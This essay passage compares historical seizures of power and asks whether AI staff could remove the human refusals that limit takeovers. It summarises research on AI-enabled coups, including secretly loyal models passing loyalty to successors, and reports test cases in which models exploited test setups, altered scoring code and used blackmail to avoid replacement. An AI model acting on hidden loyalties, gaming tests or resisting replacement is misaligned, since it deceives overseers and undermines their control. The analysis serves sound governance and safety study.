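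On 16 July 2016 the council that supervises Turkish judges suspended 2,745 of them, nearly a fifth of the judiciary. It could not have examined so many people in a day, and Johannes Hahn, the EU's enlargement commissioner, said the lists looked as if they had been prepared beforehand. The government had a motive to prepare them, because it had been fighting Gülen's followers in the police and courts since late 2013, when prosecutors opened a corruption case against ministers' families. Candidates it favoured had won control of the council in 2014. The arrests that followed the suspensions went before judges who had just seen their colleagues removed from work.

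Turkey's government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 and extended it seven times, until July 2018. Its 32 emergency decrees dismissed 125,678 public servants, mostly by listing their names in an annex without individual reasons. Institude's *Turkey's Mass Purge as Violations of the Right to Participate*, from an advocacy institute critical of the government, reports that the decree of 23 July allowed dismissal merely on suspicion of a connection to the Gülen movement. The grounds included using the messaging application ByLock, sending children to a school that the decrees had closed, and depositing money in Bank Asya, which was linked to the movement. Officials also relied on what neighbours and colleagues told them. The decrees closed more than 4,000 organisations, including 174 media outlets. In October the Constitutional Court held that it could not review emergency decrees.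 Two of its members had been in custody since July.

The navy developed a more elaborate method for officers. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı designed a spreadsheet that gave each officer a score. It was known as the FETÖ-Meter, after the government's name for the movement, and a new unit began applying it on 11 September 2016. Officers who scored below 1 point were to be watched, and those from 1 to 2 investigated. The recommendation was suspension or dismissal for scores from 2 to 3, and dismissal for scores of 3 or more. The table gives some of the items that Turkut and Yıldız list.

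| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock | 4.000 |
| Donating to an organisation that the decrees had closed | 3.000 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.800–3.000 |
| Having a relative dismissed by decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| Belonging to a union or association that the decrees had closed | 2.000 |
| Studying at the academy for general staff officers | 0.150–0.700 |
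| High marks from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Each foreign language course | 0.020–0.050 |

An officer could score more for having downloaded the application than for having taken part in the coup. A successful career could also be enough for dismissal. If the points simply add up, an officer with no connection to Gülen could reach 2.5 points by getting the maximum for good grades at military school (0.2), early promotion (0.3), high marks from superiors (0.6), work as an aide to a senior commander (0.4), general staff training (0.7) and a NATO posting (0.3). The designers presumably thought that the movement had helped its members into such posts, but officers who were simply good at their jobs would have received the same points.

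German officials in 1933 had to supply the evidence against themselves on a questionnaire, whereas the Turkish unit collected its evidence from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions. Yaycı said a written request was enough to get it. The unit obtained 19 million lines of banking data and the call and internet records of about a million telephone numbers. The system profiled at least 810,000 people. Daily Sabah (2018), a pro-government newspaper, gives the same figure and reports that it includes relatives and retired officers. Turkut and Yıldız found no law that authorised any of this.

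Their evidence on the scoring is good, because a pro-government journalist published the list of criteria and Yaycı confirmed it was genuine. Their account of how the navy used it depends more on ten dismissed officers, all refugees or asylum seekers in Europe, whom they found through personal contacts. They conclude that all of the more than 20,000 dismissals from the armed forces since the coup were based on the score. This cannot be right, because the government had already dismissed large numbers of officers in July, before the scoring unit existed. According to a news report they cite, the system had picked out about 4,500 officers by September 2018.

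The score therefore does not explain why the takeover was fast. Judges were purged first, from lists made without the spreadsheet, and one interviewee who had worked in the unit said that it had also started from existing lists. The score mattered later, because it let the purge continue and reach people whom nobody had suspected in July. Five of the ten interviewees had received promotions or important posts after the coup attempt. By April 2021 the defence ministry had dismissed 21,650 officers, about two and a half times the number of soldiers who had officially taken part in the attempt.

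### Italy and Hungary

Mussolini had only 35 of the 535 seats in the lower house when the king appointed him in October 1922, so he began with a coalition. In 1923 parliament passed a law giving two thirds of the seats to the largest list if it won at least a quarter of the vote, and the Fascists and their allies won the election of April 1924 amid violence and fraud. In June Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced the election. Most opposition deputies then walked out of parliament and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini, but the king kept him in office.

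Mussolini destroyed most of the remaining checks after January 1925, when he told parliament that he took responsibility for Fascist violence and dared it to impeach him. Over the next 22 months he made himself answerable only to the king, replaced elected mayors with appointed officials and, after an attempt on his life, banned the other parties. Italy's four-year seizure of power therefore consisted of about two years of coalition politics and two years in which he built the dictatorship in stages.

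In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the list vote and two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without a coalition partner or a decree. Within three years it had written a new constitution, filled the Constitutional Court with its own nominees and restricted the court's powers. It also lowered the judges' retirement age, which removed about a tenth of them. Press freedom declined more slowly, as businessmen close to the government bought newspapers and broadcasters. Nord and colleagues record a total fall for Hungary of 0.451 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. This is the largest fall among the declines they studied that did not follow a recent democratic opening.

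Hungary also shows that a slow seizure can leave one check, elections, in place for a long time. On 12 April 2026 the opposition party Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the list vote against 38.61 per cent for Fidesz, on a record turnout of 79.56 per cent (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). Its leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Fidesz until two years earlier (Axios, *Earthquake in Hungary*, 2026). Orbán conceded that night. The final count gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats (Reuters, *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, 2026).

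The electoral system favours the largest party. This had benefited Orbán for sixteen years, but it now gave his opponent, Magyar, 71 per cent of the seats for 53 per cent of the list vote. If Magyar had not won two-thirds of the seats, the Constitutional Court could have blocked his reforms (Keystone-SDA 2026, *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority*). In his first hundred days, he used the system's concentrated powers to remove Orbán's appointees, including the president (Heitzer 2026, *Ungarn*). *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's account of the same period, is sympathetic to the new government but raises the questions of how much latitude democrats should give it and whether it will reform the rules that favour the majority.

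### What set the pace

Emergency powers helped in Germany and Turkey, where they let the government arrest or dismiss people without the usual procedure, but they were not essential. Gottwald used none, Orbán did without them for years, and Bukele had already taken over the constitutional court when he declared his emergency. Fujimori had no lawful power to close Congress but closed it anyway. South Korea's president used the strongest emergency power in his constitution and still failed.

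Control of the police or army is a more plausible explanation, because every leader who succeeded quickly had it at the outset or gained it within days. In Czechoslovakia the Communists controlled the police and the militia, and the defence minister, Ludvík Svoboda, sympathised with the party. But Mussolini and Orbán also commanded the police, and they took years. Control of force allowed a quick takeover but did not require one. Mussolini at first needed votes in parliament, and Orbán already had enough votes to change the law whenever he wanted.

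Earlier damage to the checks explains more of the difference in speed. Germany had been governed by decree since 1930, and the national government had taken over Prussia in 1932. Czechoslovakia had allowed no party outside the governing coalition since 1945, so the twelve ministers who resigned in 1948 had no organised opposition to join. In Turkey, the government had spent more than two years before the 2016 coup attempt removing or transferring its opponents in the police and courts. El Salvador's old parties had collapsed, and voters had given Bukele the two-thirds majority he needed to dismiss the judges. A weakness in this argument is that historians look for such damage once they know a takeover succeeded, and they would probably find some in most countries.

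A crisis mainly affected how much of the public went along. Inflation and guerrilla war made Fujimori's coup popular, and the attempted coup in Turkey won Erdoğan support even from people who had opposed him. South Korea had no comparable emergency in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol spoke of "anti-state forces", but people could see that the streets were quiet. A crisis can also threaten the leader himself. The crisis over Matteotti's murder nearly brought Mussolini down before it ended in dictatorship.

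Mass parties seem to affect how far a seizure of power reaches more than how fast it starts. Fujimori and Bukele took over the top of the state without one, and in Peru most associations kept their own leaders. The Nazis and the Czechoslovak Communists had members in almost every office and club, and used them to expel colleagues. Italy's Fascists also had a mass party, but their takeover was slow.

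Foreign pressure usually came too late to stop a seizure but could change what followed. The United States suspended aid to Peru, and Fujimori agreed to hold elections for a new congress within the year, which his supporters won. The EU's highest court ruled against Hungary's early retirement of judges in November 2012, but by then others held their posts. The EU later withheld billions from Hungary over the rule of law, and Magyar campaigned partly on getting the money back. EU membership may also be one reason Orbán kept to legal forms and multiparty elections, though this is hard to prove.

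### How quickly opponents reacted

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where his opponents had a majority. Police blocked the gates and soldiers arrived by helicopter, but many members climbed over the fence, and staff barricaded the doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members in the chamber, including some from Yoon's own party, voted to demand an end to martial law. Because this was a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, the constitution obliged him to comply, and he did so before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

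The Reichstag had a similar right but could not use it against the Reichstag Fire Decree, because Hindenburg had dissolved parliament four weeks earlier. A South Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly, so its members were still in office and could act within three hours by holding a single vote. The soldiers' reluctance to use force was just as important, since a few hundred determined troops could have cleared the building.

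Acting quickly was not enough to stop a seizure of power. The Czechoslovak ministers acted within a week of the dispute over the police, but they had not won over the other ministers or agreed a plan with Beneš, and their resignations left Gottwald in control of the cabinet. The Italian deputies who walked out of parliament in 1924 waited more than six months for the king to act while Mussolini was vulnerable. Both groups gave up the seats from which they could have voted against the government.

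Carolina Plescia, quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, argues that early action is very important because damaged institutions are much harder to restore. The South Korean case supports her. Hungary's voters reversed course after sixteen years, but they needed a two-thirds majority to undo the legal safeguards protecting the system.

### The problem of choosing cases by outcome

Seven of the eight cases in the table are seizures that succeeded, at least for a time. We can see what those seizures had in common, but not whether failed attempts shared the same features. The most useful failure to compare is Guatemala, where President Jorge Serrano copied Fujimori in May 1993 by closing Congress and the Supreme Court. Like Fujimori, he faced a guerrilla war, had a weak party and at first had the army's support. But the Constitutional Court declared his action void, businessmen, unions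 and civic groups protested, and the army abandoned him. He was out of office in about a week. If Serrano had succeeded, he would probably be on every list of fast takeovers, and people would attribute his success to the factors he shared with Fujimori.

V-Dem's data are useful here because they cover every country, including those where little changed. Its researchers look for years in which a country's electoral democracy score changes by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If such changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years, they count as an episode. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were in an episode of decline. Of these, 28 had been democracies when it began, and 15 of those 28 no longer are.

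The 54 per cent figure is not a declining democracy's chance of breaking down. Eight of the 13 survivors joined the list only this year or last, so their declines may have further to go. The list also covers only episodes still under way, so it no longer includes Russia and Turkey, whose new regimes are stable, or South Korea and Mauritius, which recovered.

Nord and colleagues put the United States at 0.79 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. By their measure, a fall of that size took Orbán more than four years, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia eight, and Erdoğan and India's Narendra Modi about a decade. They call the American speed unprecedented in modern history, but their own data contain 35 larger one-year falls since 1789. Six of these have come since 2000, five after military coups and one after the self-coup in Tunisia. The claim makes sense only for elected leaders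 who expand their powers without a coup. It also depends on judgement, because experts supply many of the scores and may react more strongly to a government they dislike.

Those six do not include Turkey in 2016 or El Salvador in 2021, which appear on V-Dem's index as steep parts of longer declines, although in each country the government disabled the highest court within months. Annual scores can also make a takeover of five days look the same as one of eleven months. V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in election years, which limits how far a score can fall between elections.

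Gradual seizures also take longer to show up in the data. The researchers date Cambodia's current decline from 2015, but each year's loss was so small that the country did not appear on their list until the 2026 report.

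## Loyal staff as a limit on seizing institutions, and whether AI removes it

President Yoon's martial law in South Korea failed partly because his soldiers were reluctant to use force against members of parliament. The idea that rulers depend on such people is centuries old. In the sixteenth century, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and that his subjects lend him the rest. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him. He thought that about six men had the tyrant's ear, 600 owed their positions to those six, and 6,000 owed theirs to the 600. In the eighteenth century, David Hume wrote that even a despot who drove his subjects by force had to win over his own guards.

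Anyone who seizes an institution needs people to run it. In 1933 the Nazis relied mostly on the existing staff because they had too few capable people of their own. AI substitution, the use of AI systems to replace people whose cooperation an institution needs to act, might give a future ruler another way to staff institutions.

### The shortage of capable Nazis

When Hitler took office, few members of the Nazi Party had run a ministry, a court or a large company. The party improvised by sending commissioners into ministries, town halls, unions and firms. In the factories, O'Byrne writes, gangs from the SA and the Nazi factory organisation took over the jobs and offices of the works councillors they threw out. They moved faster than the committee the party had set up to plan the attack on the unions.

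This interference was a problem for a government that had promised to reduce unemployment. At the end of June 1933 Hitler gave Hugenberg's economics ministry to Kurt Schmitt, the head of the insurance company Allianz, passing over Otto Wagener, the party official who had forced his way into the industrialists' association. On 6 July Hitler told the Reich governors that the revolution must not become a permanent condition. He said they should not dismiss a good businessman because he was not yet a Nazi, especially if the Nazi who replaced him knew nothing about business. *GERMANY ENCHAINED* (1933), a cable report in New Zealand's Horowhenua Chronicle, reported that the governors now had to suppress unauthorised interference with industry. *FIGHT FOR POWER WON* (1933), in the Taranaki Daily News, quoted the new priorities as educating Germans for the new state and fighting unemployment.

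The activists still expected to be rewarded, and some of them wanted a second revolution. In one of the documents discussed in *Counterrevolution in 1933 as Viewed in Two Documents Addressed to Vice-Chancellor Papen*, a conservative who feared the SA claimed that it had become a Praetorian Guard that no longer obeyed Hitler. This was an exaggeration, but Hitler was worried too. *Protocol of Hitler's Speech to Gauleiters on the Role of the NSDAP* (1934) records that in February 1934 he demanded absolute obedience from the regional party leaders and told them that their main task was to win popular support for the government.

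When Hitler had the SA's leaders killed in June 1934, he depended on the SS and the army. Each group of followers had its own demands, and he needed another group's help to satisfy or destroy it.

### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence on human followers. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

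They identify three risk factors, one of which is open loyalty to a single leader. In their military example, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so his demand for obedience sounds reasonable, and in a crisis few people will delay the purchase to argue about it.

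An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive of the company that developed it, and still pass its tests. If AI systems build their successors, one compromised generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, long before any army buys the product. The three authors thought that hiding this from colleagues would be very difficult in 2025. It would become easier if AI replaced the engineers who might notice, so the need for human staff also protects the public from the leaders of AI companies.

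The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A few people with sole control of these copies could use them to hack other people's autonomous weapons, or to design and build their own without workers who might report the plan.

A leader would not need to automate the whole army. Past coups succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. AI could also help a leader who never used soldiers. Governments have legal powers that they cannot use fully because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every opponent for every minor offence.

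| Risk factor | Main safeguards that Forethought proposes |
|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Train AI systems to follow the law; divide control of military AI among several officials; forbid partisan use of government AI |
| Secret loyalty | Let outside auditors examine models, training data and code; use several independent developers for military systems; apply security rules to senior executives too |
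| Exclusive access | Share advanced capabilities among companies, branches of government and the public where safe; disclose what models can do; avoid a single national AI project |

The three authors concede the obvious weakness that a leader on the way to power could remove many of these safeguards. They reply that some are hard for a leader to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. They also expect that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Papen's return to power in 1933 fits this fairly well, but Hitler had tried to overthrow the republic ten years earlier, when his chances were poor.

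### The staff who did not need replacing

The German case is a strong objection to the idea that replacing officials with AI matters much. Most officials stayed in 1933 and did what the new ministers asked, so Hitler had little need to replace them. A future leader with equally cooperative officials could take over the government with its existing staff. None of the other fast seizures of power since 1922 needed AI either.

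A leader can seize institutions quickly without AI, but AI could still matter to one whose staff refused to cooperate. The refusals that defeated Kapp in 1920 would have mattered much less if he could have run the ministries, the central bank and the power stations without their staff.

AI would probably have made little difference to the speed of Hitler's takeover, but after his first months in power it could have made the purge of the civil service much deeper. Some ministries resisted parts of the purge because they could not do without the staff. If AI could have done those employees' work competently, the party could have ignored the ministries' objections.

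AI might also help a ruler without replacing anyone. Officials who know that AI can do their jobs have less bargaining power, much as the presence of six million unemployed people weakened the German unions' threat to strike. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be, because there is no known case of a government using AI to overcome its own staff's refusal to cooperate.

### The company that supplies the AI

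A ruler who replaces officials with AI systems depends on the systems' maker, who may refuse to cooperate. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tested this. As with the law firms, the comparison with Germany concerns only how institutions respond to pressure.

According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Claude was the only AI authorised to handle classified information when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government held that a contractor should not decide how the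 armed forces use a tool within the law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, in March, he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),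 the judges took two episodes into account. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation, and the court found this fear reasonable even though nobody had shown Anthropic meant harm.

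*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

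Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not keep the Pentagon from using AI. On 31 August, four days after Lin's ruling, defence officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Forethought was right that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own, but it can change suppliers. As in Granovetter's threshold model, one company's refusal matters much more if others refuse too.

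This creates a tension among Forethought's safeguards. Buying military AI from several developers makes it harder for one company to control an army through secret loyalties, but it also makes each company's refusal easier to ignore. If the government depended on a single company, that company's refusal would be a stronger check, but its executives would hold unelected power. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Lin's decision but argued that Congress should protect people from surveillance by law, so that they don't have to rely on companies to refuse.

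### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

The refusal could also be built into the AI system. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The proposal covers both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful orders, as Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains. The paper calls the alternative "AI henchmen", which obey the law when getting caught would hurt their employer and break it when the benefit outweighs the risk.

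In a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues set in 2032, an American president orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election rival. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating foreign hackers to hide who was responsible. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could go to prison for obeying it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith calling this threat to subordinates "a very powerful check" on officials. Nobody can threaten an AI agent with prison, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse such orders.

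Earlier proposals of this kind would have translated a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and compare this to expecting a knife to retract its blade if it could tell that someone was about to use it for murder. Agents could still take some legal risks, since lawyers often disagree about what the law allows. For government work, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

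Law-following AI would protect much better against people who seize power illegally than against a government that can change the law. In 1920, a law-following system in the Chancellery would have refused Kapp, as Brecht did. In March 1933 it would have refused to help the Nazis drive municipal officials out of their posts, because no law yet allowed that. But from 28 February it would probably have helped to arrest Communists under the Reichstag Fire Decree, and after 7 April it would have processed the dismissal of Jewish officials. Even a system that put the constitution first would have had few clear grounds to refuse, because the Enabling Act let the cabinet depart from the constitution.

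Officials in 1933 were hardly a better check than an AI system trained to obey every valid statute, as Schlegelberger's change of position over van der Lubbe showed. But a few people did resist lawful orders by delaying them, which such a system would not do.

Laws may also be too weak for AI even when nobody has changed them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when one person does it and harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. An official who reads a few public posts does little harm, but a system that reads everyone's posts and links them to other records is conducting mass surveillance. This is why the phrase "all lawful purposes" was important in the Pentagon dispute.

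### Agents that exceed their authority

O'Keefe and colleagues called the AI agents of early 2025 "brittle and unreliable". Agents have become far more capable since then, but in several tests AI models have gone beyond what their developers intended. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for the o1 models describes a test of hacking skills in which the computer that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model exploited a mistake in the test set-up to start a new copy and read the answer from it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several leading models had cheated to raise their scores, for example by altering the code that scored them. The same month, Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers, placed in simulated companies, sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few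 alternatives, and it had seen no such case in real use.

If later agents behave in the same way, a ruler who replaced his staff with them would be taking a serious risk, because they might not carry out his orders as he meant them or let him replace them. In this respect they would resemble the SA, which helped Hitler attack his opponents and then became a threat to him.

Unreliability is a poor substitute for a human refusal, though. Brecht refused because he judged that Kapp had no lawful authority, whereas the models in these tests were trying to pass a test or avoid replacement. An agent that exceeds its orders in a purge or a wave of arrests could also make things worse for the victims. The unreliability may be temporary too, because developers are working hard to make agents stay within their instructions, which businesses and armies both want. If they succeed without also training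 agents to refuse unlawful orders, the agents will be more useful to a would-be dictator.

### What governments delegate and where it would matter

American government agencies use AI widely, but mostly for staff work. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Konkel's *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (2026) reports that the agency, which supplies the armed forces, already had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously in September. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut one of the army's cybersecurity tasks from 100 hours to 15.

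Civilian agencies vary more. In November a senior official at the health department said that employees there could use AI to compare and analyse documents but had no AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of federal agencies plan to try agents, but fewer than a third have rules for overseeing them or a documented procedure for shutting them off. It also reports that Virginia used AI agents to cut permit processing time by nearly 80 per cent.

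The US armed forces are moving their use of AI closer to combat. In November the news agency Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026) summarised a review of ten military and intelligence projects. The review was by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The military's main priority is recognising targets automatically. Special Operations Command is developing a system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. The Marine Corps is testing networks of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders.

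The table compares this work with the jobs in which people have refused, delayed or hesitated.

| Staff | Example of refusal, delay or hesitation | AI use or development in American government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | South Korean troops were reluctant to use force in parliament in 2024 | Target recognition and coordinated drones |
| Senior officials | Brecht kept the Chancellery's stamps from Kapp in 1920 | Help with reports and analysis; people still hold the legal authority |
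| Staff who process cases | A pensions office in Chemnitz delayed the dismissal of Kurt Büttner until 1939 | Agents for logistics, permits and other routine work |
| Power and transport workers | Strikers shut down Berlin's electricity and transport in 1920 | Replacing them would require robots capable of manual work |

AI has made the most progress in routine office work, where German officials mostly conformed in 1933. Replacing such officials with AI would therefore remove few open refusals, but it would remove the delays that protected people like Büttner and the witnesses who could tell a court or a newspaper what their office was doing.

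This could happen without any plan to create a loyal workforce. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October an Agriculture Department official called it "untenable" to keep a human checking the AI's work after staff cuts. An agency that saves money this way also loses people who might have objected to an unlawful order, even if nobody had thought of them as a check.

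Soldiers are a different case because their refusal can stop a seizure of power outright. A small force of autonomous machines could clear a parliament, so replacing soldiers with machines would be most dangerous in the units that a leader could send to a parliament, a broadcaster or a court. None of the American projects described above would replace those units yet. But in autumn 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. That rule would be easier to build into such a command now than to impose once the command has its own forces.

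## Other conditions of 1933 that AI could strengthen or weaken

Besides obedient staff, Hitler's government depended on police files about its opponents, decrees that made its actions lawful, a public that hurried to conform, and rivals who had only hours or days to respond. AI could change each of these conditions even if it replaced no soldiers.

Court rulings and official figures document some of these effects. Others rest on published but untested arguments, and a few are guesses based on the German case. Most of the documented evidence is American, and as with the law firms, the comparison does not imply that the two governments are alike.

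### Two forecasts

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments respond to their citizens partly because they need them, both as voters and to pay taxes, run government offices and serve in the police and army. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, any government could end up in that position, even if it still held elections. Kulveit and his colleagues expect governments to move this way for ordinary reasons, such as competition with other states, lower costs, and the appeal of a workforce that does not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

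Nobody in this scenario plans a coup. It resembles 1930 to 1932, when parliament gradually stopped legislating, more than 1933. But a later seizure of power would be easier if citizens had already lost their leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress, which is highly unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. This objection counts most against the end of the scenario, in which people permanently lose their influence. A government could weaken one court or ministry with much less capable AI.

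The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from building usable products and from organisations adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

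They also cite a study from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now old, but in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect slow effects even if the models improve quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, beginning with the claim that adoption is slow.

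Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, and that regulation often keeps it slow. This should restrain a hospital or an ordinary government agency, but it would restrain a ruler seizing power much less if he did not mind dismissing the wrong people and could change the regulations himself.

### Records

In 1933 the police arrested Communists from existing lists, but the government needed months of questionnaires to find officials with a Jewish grandparent. Local registers already contained this information, but nobody could combine them quickly.

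Since 2025 the American government has made it much easier to combine records in this way. An executive order requires agency heads to share unclassified records with other agencies and obtain "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The order's stated aims are to reduce duplication and help detect overpayments and fraud (White House, *Executive Order 14243*, 2025). In June 2025 the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data*, 2025). These records include medical histories and family court information (Totenberg and Ononye, *Supreme Court grants DOGE access to confidential Social Security records*, 2025).

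The best-documented case is SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship or immigration status. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an appeals court order, describes how SAVE changed. For almost 40 years it mainly searched the department's own immigration records, usually for one person at a time. It could not normally confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let users submit many names at once.

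To check its voters, a state now sends their names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. The department forwards them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each item matches its files and whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state sent only part of a number and the administration finds a match, the department also receives the full number for its own records. When SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the department may tell the state to contact that person, who may then have to prove citizenship.

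At least 25 states used the expanded SAVE system to check at least 67 million voter registrations, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the system broke three laws, including the Privacy Act, and that some states had removed citizens from their voter rolls because of wrong data (CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*). The government replied that wrongful removals were rare and that the states, not SAVE, decided who could vote.

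Checking that voters are citizens is a lawful aim, unlike excluding officials because of their grandparents. But in both cases the government used records to raise a doubt, and the person affected had to produce papers to settle it.

SAVE compares names, dates and numbers, which does not require AI. AI could also read material with no fixed format, such as emails, case notes and online posts, and infer people's opinions from it. The idea that AI would make a political purge faster is still a guess, and the Turkish navy needed only a spreadsheet to score its officers. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. They take this as evidence that AI is adopted slowly, but it is also evidence that governments can sort people without modern AI.

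AI screening could also fail in ways that are hard to notice. One American hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A system trained on past dismissals to predict disloyalty would probably make a similar mistake by learning mainly whom officials already suspected. Many innocent people would lose their jobs, though a ruler might not care.

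The strongest protection in the American case is that the states keep their own voter rolls, so the system could scan only the rolls that a state chose to submit. In Germany the national government had removed this obstacle by 18 March 1933, when it or its allies controlled every state's interior ministry.

### Legal cover

Hitler's ministers had the Reichstag Fire Decree ready within a day of the fire, so they did not need help with drafting. They needed Hindenburg's signature and, for the Enabling Act, a two-thirds majority, and AI could not have supplied either.

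Faster drafting would have been more useful afterwards. The civil service law initially did not cover some long-serving Communists, and an AI drafting tool could probably have found that gap at once.

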